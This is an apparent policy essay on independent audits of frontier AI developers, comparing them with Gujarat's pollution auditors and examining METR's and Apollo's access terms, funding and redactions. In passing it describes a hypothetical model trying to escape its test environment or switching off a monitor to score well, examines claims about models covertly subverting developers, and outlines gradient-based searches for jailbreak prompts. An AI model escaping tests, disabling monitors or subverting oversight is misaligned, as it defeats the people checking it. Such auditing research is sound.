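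- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

A 20% chance of a re-check adds up to a large risk for an auditor who falsifies results repeatedly. If an auditor did so at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the probability of avoiding every re-check would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

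Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Only 7% of audit readings there for suspended particles in smoke were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the re-checks. Auditors often reported levels just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

| Late in the second year | Old system | New system |
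|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it), in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, in re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often audits showed a pass than re-checks did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported passing readings 18 percentage points less often under the new system, so the drop wasn't simply due to better auditors choosing to join it. Changing auditors' incentives made a large difference, at least in Gujarat, although the psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues had suggested that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

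Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator punished extreme pollution far more often. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% for plants just above the limit.

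The evidence that the reform reduced pollution is weaker than the evidence that it improved reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks that difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

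The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but no comparison group had the other changes without the bonuses. Two years may also be too short to see whether the engineers doing the re-checks would eventually have colluded with the auditors.

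### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already required auditors to be certified, limited their workload and made them rotate, yet they still made up results when their clients hired and paid them. The most useful lesson for AI is that rules and qualified auditors weren't enough. AI evaluators' promises of independence therefore deserve less weight than who can hire them next year.

Assigning auditors at random would be much harder. In the first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms for 473 plants. AI has a handful of small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If three groups were qualified to audit Heron and two had already worked closely with its developer, a random draw would pick the group that hadn't only a third of the time. Duflo and her co-authors note that assignments may have to last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. It could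 take months to understand how Heron's developer trains and monitors its models.

A more basic problem with re-checks is that two teams can get different results from the same AI model even if neither hides anything. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same spot with the same equipment. But suppose an auditor sees Heron try to leave its test environment in 4% of runs, and a second team sees it in 9%. The first team may have hidden something, or the second may have given Heron different tools, worded the task differently or tested a newer version. Anka Reuel, the Stanford researcher, told NPR that results can vary for more reasons when an evaluation covers a whole system instead of a single model, and for more still when it covers several agents working together.

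Paying bonuses for accuracy could therefore backfire. If nobody knows the right answer, an auditor can earn the bonus by guessing what the second team will say, and both may settle on a conventional test that misses the danger. Re-checks of records would work better, because two teams should agree about when a test took place, who approved an exception and whether the model on sale is the one that staff tested.

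AI would also need a higher rate of re-checks. If a developer has two major audits a year and each has a 20% chance of a re-check, there is a 64% chance that nobody re-checks either. With so few developers, someone could afford to re-check every major audit.

The plants cleaned up because a regulator was ready to act on the results. An honest report about Heron might change very little if nobody could impose a penalty comparable to cutting off a factory's electricity.

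### Ways to pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the auditor directly, and the developer can afford almost any fee. Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, a consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. The two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Andersen's consulting work for Enron is a good reason to agree. Funding from the developer also depends on its relationship with the auditor, so it could stop when the auditor causes the developer trouble.

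METR relies on donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It hasn't accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations.

But METR does accept free tokens to run the companies' models, and it uses a significant number of them. Suppose an evaluation needs 10,000 agent runs at $100 each. Free use is then worth $1 million, and an evaluator that offended the developer might have to find that much elsewhere. Free use is less worrying than a fee because METR can't spend it on salaries, but losing it would still matter to METR.

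Donors also have their own opinions, and a foundation set up to prevent AI catastrophes may prefer to fund alarming research over reassuring research. Koivula and Tlaie object mainly that donations are unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow quickly.

**A pooled levy.** Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they expected to bring in $10–50 million per company in 2025.

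Spending has grown a lot since then. A 0.05% levy on all the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 would raise about $365 million. But much of that spending is on computers they rent to others, and a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending of its own. Anthropic would owe about $4.5 million for the first half of 2026 even if all its spending on compute and infrastructure counted. A levy on the cost of compute, whether bought or rented, would be fairer.

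This is the closest option to Gujarat's central pool, although the researchers filled that pool with money raised for the study rather than contributions from the plants. A voluntary fund could also lose its largest contributor after one bad report. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial money and bring together the founding members. Unless outsiders control the fund's board, the companies would still be choosing their auditors as a group.

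**Insurers.** A boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It grew into TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. An insurer has good reason to want accurate findings because it pays for the damage. Suppose it covers up to $1 billion of damage from Heron, and an audit leads to repairs that cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 5% to 3%. The insurer would save an average of $20 million a year, so a $1 million audit would be worth paying for.

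But an insurer never owes more than its policy limit, so, like a firm that can't lose more than it is worth, it has little reason to pay for extra tests of the worst dangers. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are hard to insure because they are global, and they think insurance would need strong liability laws to work.

**The state** can pay auditors from taxes without the consent of developers or donors, so this option could expand the most. But it also depends on politics, because a government could underfund an auditor it disliked, or be lenient with a developer that had promised to build a data centre in a marginal constituency.

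| Who pays | Main source of bias | Stability | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Fear of losing the client | Low | Very large |
| Donors | Donors' views, and free model use | Low to moderate | Small so far |
| A pooled levy | Company influence over the fund | Moderate, or high if compulsory | Large |
| Insurers | Little interest in losses above the policy limit | Moderate | Uncertain |
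| The state | Political pressure | Changes with governments | Very large |

A compulsory levy under outside control looks like the best way to fund the auditor. The auditor would not have to fear losing a particular client, and its funding would grow with the industry. Until such a levy exists, donations are probably better than direct payment because they leave the auditor more independent.

### How small the field is

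Money alone wouldn't quickly make the field large. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, an automated summary of METR's announcement, puts METR's share of that grant at about $17 million. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Accenture's promised investment averages at least $200 million a year, more than 13 times the $15 million total for those three areas.

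As of November 2026, METR listed 27 technical and six operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff. Putting six people inside each of five developers would take 30 people, more than its whole technical staff. They would also have no time for METR's other research, including the basic measurement work that every auditor needs.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". He is right that money is a constraint, but a sudden increase in funding could make it harder to keep auditors independent. Most of the people best qualified to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. If new auditing firms hire from those companies, their staff may still own shares in their former employers, have friends there and think the way people there do.

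### METR and the bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider could, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous behaviour early. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

SE Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR can't check Anthropic at all, because the two organisations have close social ties, METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access, which only partly answer the criticism.

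Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR also does not share the embedded team's work with colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, which should prevent one project from being used as leverage in another. These measures do not prevent friendships between evaluators and Anthropic staff, and working every day on Anthropic's laptops in its offices will probably create more of them.

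The staffing objection is hard to dispute. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each of the six METR researchers. The researchers can still investigate a few important questions well, but if they report no problem in a part of the company they did not have time to examine, the public learns almost nothing about that part.

The most serious objection is that the developer can revoke access. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't replace one who asks awkward questions. By contrast, Anthropic chose METR, and the arrangement is voluntary. METR's record shows how much evaluators depend on developers' cooperation. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists between March 2023 and September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models whose parameters anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

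METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and that nobody should consider either model "audited". Its later work goes much further, but a developer can still end it.

Gyges's conclusion is too strong, though. METR and Redwood Research found real flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, so an evaluator that isn't fully independent can still find problems.

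How much weight to give an auditor's finding depends on whether it is good or bad news about the system. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of running an unsafe system. A strict auditor flags 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A friendly auditor, who needs more convincing, flags 50% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones.

| Auditor | Chance the system is unsafe after an alarm | Chance it is unsafe after a clean report |
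|---|---|---|
| Strict | 67% | 5% |
| Friendly | 86% | 11% |

When an auditor is friendly with the developer it audits, its criticism is stronger evidence than a less friendly auditor's would be, because it had good reason to stay quiet, and its approval is weaker evidence. People should therefore take METR very seriously when it criticises Anthropic, but they need more than its approval to be reassured. Unfortunately, approval is what a developer would most like to show its customers and regulators.

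### Public evaluators

The closest equivalents to bank examiners in AI are government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They don't need a developer's money, and their staff may be able to see classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private evaluator couldn't. The technology site Doolpa (2026) reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, extending its programme to all five major American developers. The developers agreed to supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could measure the models' capabilities.

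These agreements are also voluntary. A bank examiner can insist on seeing a document, but a public evaluator without legal powers can only ask, as METR does. A private auditor with a statutory right of access would therefore be better able to get documents than a public institute without one.

Public evaluators can also face pressure from their own government. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and has said he doesn't want to slow the industry down. A CAISI official who found something alarming in an American model might hesitate to publish it, even if the official was independent of the company. Private evaluators with donors in several countries have less to fear from any one government.

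Public inspection does not always work better than private auditing. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. The experiment succeeded by combining the two. Private auditors did most of the measuring, someone other than the plants assigned them, paid them and rechecked their work, and a public regulator could act on their findings.

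Governments could use the same division of labour for AI. A public body could assign private evaluators to developers, and its own scientists could repeat some of the evaluators' work. But the public body and the evaluators would need some independence from each other. The UK AI Security Institute funds METR and works with it, so the institute would be an awkward choice to re-check METR's findings. The two might also miss the same problems.

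### Who would audit the auditors

The usual first step is accreditation, in which a recognised body certifies that an auditor is competent and independent. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, collected proposals for AI auditors. The American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, recommended licences, ethical standards, peer review and inspections. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, wanted auditors to be liable if they falsely assured people that a company complies with the rules.

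Accrediting auditors requires a definition of independence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. It forbids auditors from having conflicts of interest, and its independence test covers other services the auditor sold the company in the previous 12 months. A similar rule for AI might well disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic while their joint business continues.

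Strict independence rules would also shrink the supply of auditors. The NTIA warns that there may not be enough people who are both qualified and fully independent, and that requiring credentials could keep out capable newcomers. If ten groups can evaluate Heron's cyber abilities and eight have worked for its developer, a strict rule leaves only two, which could then charge high prices. A looser rule might allow past work but require the auditor to disclose it and wait a year before starting the audit.

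Some commenters also told the agency that an auditor can meet every formal test of independence and still favor whoever pays it. Accreditation is therefore weak protection on its own. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and a registry such as California's can list evaluators without showing how well they do their work.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit created by Sarbanes-Oxley to oversee accountants, goes further. It decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. An AI version could also assign auditors to developers and re-check the audits. If five developers each had two audits a year at $1 million apiece, and re-checking each audit cost half as much, the total would be $15 million a year, about 4% of what the levy might raise from the four largest spenders.

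The board's hardest problem would be punishing a bad auditor. In a field with 42 firms, a regulator can ban one without much disruption. If only four groups could audit frontier developers, banning one would remove a quarter of the field, and the board might settle for a warning. The board would also have to hire inspectors from the same small circle of experts, who might later want jobs with the auditors they inspect. It would therefore have to help new auditors start up, since its threat to ban one is credible only if others are ready to take over.

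The board would also need supervision, and so would any body added to supervise it. The NTIA suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on its quality. If Heron's auditor reports that the developer cut a five-day test to two days, readers can judge whether "minor deviation" was a fair description.

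## What auditors may see and publish

Readers can judge whether a shortened test was a "minor deviation" only if the auditor saw the test log and the developer let the auditor publish the dates. Developers and evaluators argued about both conditions for much of autumn 2026.

### Six grades of access

An auditor can have at least six grades of access. The grades aren't strictly ordered, since an auditor could interview twenty engineers without ever running the model, but each helps answer a question that the others mostly don't.

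| Access | What an auditor of Heron could find out | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a customer can get past the filters | Abilities that the filters hide |
| Model internals | What Heron could do without its safeguards | Why it behaves as it does inside the company |
| Training data and logs | Whether the scoring rewarded cheating, and what Heron did at work | Anything the company didn't record |
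| Documents | Whether managers followed the safety framework | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff | What worried the engineers, and who overruled them | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Continuing presence | Whether last month's answers are still true | Parts of the company the auditor has no time to visit |

Most outside evaluators have had access to little more than the public interface. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that a tester who can only type prompts and read replies can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. If a model recognises 50,000 different tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add 20 of them to the end of a request.

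An auditor with the model's parameters can search much more efficiently for prompts that produce harmful replies. They can calculate a gradient, which estimates how a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the chance of a harmful reply. If the prompt has 20 positions to vary and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token. A single gradient calculation roughly ranks them all, and the auditor can then test the most promising few hundred, keep the best and repeat.

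The auditor can also fine-tune the model. If Heron starts giving competent instructions for a cyberattack after an hour of training on a few examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already, and its refusals were hiding it. A thief who stole the parameters could do the same.

Casper and co-authors also want auditors to see training methods, code, data and internal test results. Auditors can use this information to decide where to look. For example, Heron's high score on a biology test means little if the training data contained the questions.

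Developers worry that an auditor could leak a model's parameters. Casper and co-authors suggest that auditors could work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, so that the parameters never leave the company. But the developer has to build the interface and may be able to watch which tests the auditor runs.

Documents are easier to share, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an auditor can learn from them. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of AI, but METR thought the sample, the wording and the coarse questions made the answers weak evidence. METR could tell that the argument was poor, but not whether the conclusion was wrong. It needed Anthropic's data to find out how fast the company was improving its models.

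### The September pledges and Anthropic's tiers

In an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would match this promise, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would see that information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and conclusions.

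They can do that only if the company lets them publish. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a clue to a risk. For example, knowing how much compute Heron's developer uses for each stage of training would help a rival plan its own model as well as help an auditor judge how soon a more dangerous successor might arrive.

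Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and don't need approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. The top tier, which includes only METR, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

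Approval rights can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten evaluators each finish a review, and three of the reviews are unfavourable. If the company approves all seven favourable reviews but only one of the others, readers see one unfavourable review in eight instead of three in ten, and they can't tell that two are missing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has withheld reviews in this way, and SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

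METR's six-person team has much stronger rights. Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. Reuters reports that the team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead lists these as things Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. Under both accounts, Anthropic can keep all three from the public.

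Few people would object to protecting customer data. Secrecy about architecture is harder to justify, because architecture can affect safety. If a new design let Heron do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, rather than in text, the staff who monitor that reasoning could read less of it. METR might be able to report that monitoring had become less reliable without describing the design. Legal privilege could also cover too much if a company ran embarrassing internal inquiries through its lawyers.

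### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it called the first phase of embedded evaluations. The assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include saved copies of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

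Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers, which OpenAI calls subversion:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo's work is closer to a strict audit than most outside testing, because OpenAI has made claims that evidence could contradict. The claim about internal use is the easiest to refute, since one recorded attempt would be enough, but it is very hard to confirm. OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and to behaviour those systems flagged. If Apollo looked only at flagged cases, it would learn little about attempts the monitors missed.

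A random sample of the other records would help, but it could miss rare attempts. If Apollo read 1,000 sampled records and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A model that carried out a million tasks a month could then have made up to about 3,000 attempts a month that nobody noticed.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns scores. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and can sample saved copies of the model, records of its attempts and the monitors' findings. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again, which could show whether OpenAI has fixed the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in their earlier pilot.

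Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It plans to publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's role is closer to expert help than to an audit.

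The table compares the terms for Apollo with those for two separate arrangements between METR and Anthropic: the embedded team and an assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR began the assessment before the September pledges, under broader redaction rights.

| | METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
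| People | About 2.5 full-time staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October | Continuing, announced 15 October | Four months |
| Material | Internal metrics, results from unreleased models, a private risk report | Internal systems, much as the company's own risk assessors see them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Staff contact | About 15 interviews | Staff may share information as they would with colleagues | Researchers give context, but Apollo can't freely publish what they say |
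| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Veto over findings | None over the main conclusions | None | OpenAI can't remove a finding just for being unfavourable |

These terms could lead to very different reports about the same discovery. Suppose an auditor finds that Heron switched off a monitor in 40 of 10,000 training tasks because the scoring rewarded speed. Under Anthropic's lowest tier, the public might never hear of it. Under METR's acceleration assessment, the auditor could say that Heron posed a risk, but the developer could remove the number, the cause and any mention of the monitor. Under the terms for METR's embedded team, the auditor could probably publish nearly all of it. Apollo could publish the conclusion, but OpenAI might redact details of the scoring.

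Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised, because access to selected resources for particular projects isn't employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's pledge and presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. The accord calls for companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so OpenAI may well have kept that commitment without keeping Altman's stronger pledge.

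Based on the published terms, Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. An employee who notices something odd in one project can follow it into another, while an assessor with selected access has to know what to ask for. OpenAI could fix this in a later phase. One advantage of its approach is that specific claims and a deadline make it easy to tell whether the assessors finished the job, whereas a team with unrestricted access could work for a year without settling anything.

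### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the size of this speedup at one company.

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on the company's own measurements of them.

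METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

The 95% confidence interval for this estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

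The estimate also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress. In the invented example, if the true earlier rate had been 13.6 points a year instead of 10, 19 points would be only 1.4 times as fast. Another possible reason is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does.

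Results from unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. If scores usually rise by 10 points a year, a single 9-point jump would bring the first year's gain to 19 points, the same as a lasting acceleration to 19 points a year. After two years, the total gain would be 29 points with a single jump and 38 with a lasting acceleration. METR saw scores for three models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those scores made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump.

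METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right and Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. One researcher told METR that AI had made it possible to try far more ideas, each of which used to take a day or two to implement. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

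In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very loose evidence, but it could be consistent with a doubling. Suppose AI makes half the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, which might include waiting for training runs. The total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of what it was, so the company works about 1.85 times as fast overall.

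Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Across that range, a year of work achieves what used to take between about 16 months and three years.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

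### A factor of almost two

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR could compare this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above two was "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

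The public sentence was true of that indicator, but readers couldn't tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is less critical of the report's main conclusion, agreeing that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's safety framework, writing that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

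This is the best example so far of what auditors can achieve with access to private documents, since only someone who had read both versions could have found the difference. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the private version and letting it publish the criticism. But the correction came late, on 5 November, nearly four months after the date METR's review covered. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

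### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

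The roadmap argument is serious, because if one training technique accounts for much of the speedup, publishing it could help every other developer speed up too. But safety and commercial interest are both reasons for the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

METR objects that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement much more than it should. The hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. A summary might be enough if all the evidence supported one conclusion, but other scientists have much more to gain from seeing the evidence themselves when the experts who saw it disagree.

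Readers can still check some of the work by comparing the published estimates with the scores of public models, seeing how much the results change under different assumptions, and finding out whether later models keep up the faster pace. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they can't confirm the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

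Readers could see more of the evidence a year earlier. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a 2025 pilot, the public version already included much of the evidence that the company cited.

Anthropic could have redacted evidence checked without helping competitors by letting a second evaluator or a government institute examine it under the same duty of secrecy. It could also agree to publish the evidence after a fixed period. If rivals usually catch up within months, many details that are valuable secrets in November 2026 will be worth much less a year later. Some techniques might deserve to stay secret longer, in which case the company could explain why to the second evaluator.

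The narrower terms for METR's embedded team should make redactions on this scale less likely, though that depends on how Anthropic interprets those terms. A broad reading of "model architecture" might cover much of what drives the speedup. METR could object publicly, but Anthropic would still decide what was published.

### Employees who talk to auditors

Logs can show that someone turned off a monitor, but to learn the background, such as months of complaints from the team about the monitor, an auditor needs staff who feel free to talk.

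OpenAI's dismissals in October gave other staff a reason to hesitate before talking to outside evaluators. The company said it fired three people for breaking its information rules, but two of them said it was for their contact with evaluators. Both explanations could be true, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important for safety. If the rules don't make clear which conversations are allowed, cautious staff will keep quiet.

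Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a fair reason for this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or may not know all the facts. But suppose an engineer tells an auditor that Heron's monitor was off for a weekend, and only three people knew. If the auditor asks the company to confirm it, the request may reveal who talked. The auditor would do better to ask for the monitor's records for the whole quarter and find the gap there. That works only if the company kept the records and the auditor has access to them.

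The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The interviews would help most if the company also promised in writing not to punish anyone for what they said in them. The promise could still exclude secrets unrelated to safety, such as customer names.

The evaluators' open letter opposes other business ties with the companies they assess, which are one threat to independence. Company control over the report's text is another. Even an evaluator with no business ties can produce a misleading report if the company decides which staff statements and evidence the report can include.

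### Researchers without an invitation

The companies choose their embedded evaluators, so some of the most critical researchers may never be chosen. Those researchers can still test public models, but the terms of service often forbid the tests they need to run.

To find out whether Heron will help someone break into a hospital's network, a university team has to ask it for that help many times and in many ways. The developer's filters may flag the team as criminals and close its account halfway through the study. In the United States, the researchers might also worry about being sued under anti-hacking laws. Account bans mainly stop people who use their real names, because a criminal can open another account under a false one.

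*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and would protect their accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour). An independent body, such as a university, could help decide who qualifies, so that the company couldn't exclude its critics.

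Criminals could claim to be researchers, so a company would need to set conditions for protecting researchers. It could require them to register in advance, stay away from other people's data and report serious flaws privately before publishing them. Software companies already offer similar protection to people who look for security holes in their products, and researchers who break the conditions lose it.

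A safe harbour would not let the university team see Heron's logs or parameters, and the team could not confirm that Heron is safe. But the team could publish a way past the filters without the developer's approval. The developer could not redact the finding, because the team would not have signed an agreement allowing redactions.

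## Laws that require audits, and what follows a bad result

A university team that publishes a way past Heron's filters can embarrass the developer, but it can't make the developer fix anything. That takes legal authority, which consists of three powers:

- compelling an audit, so that the developer can't refuse it or cut it short
- setting the standard that the auditor applies
- imposing a consequence, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model, if the developer falls short

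A government can have any of these without the others. It could force Heron's developer to hire an auditor but let the developer write the standard. It could also punish the developer after an accident even if the developer had never been audited. A politician who promises "mandatory audits" may be promising only that developers will have to undergo them.

### What the existing rules provide

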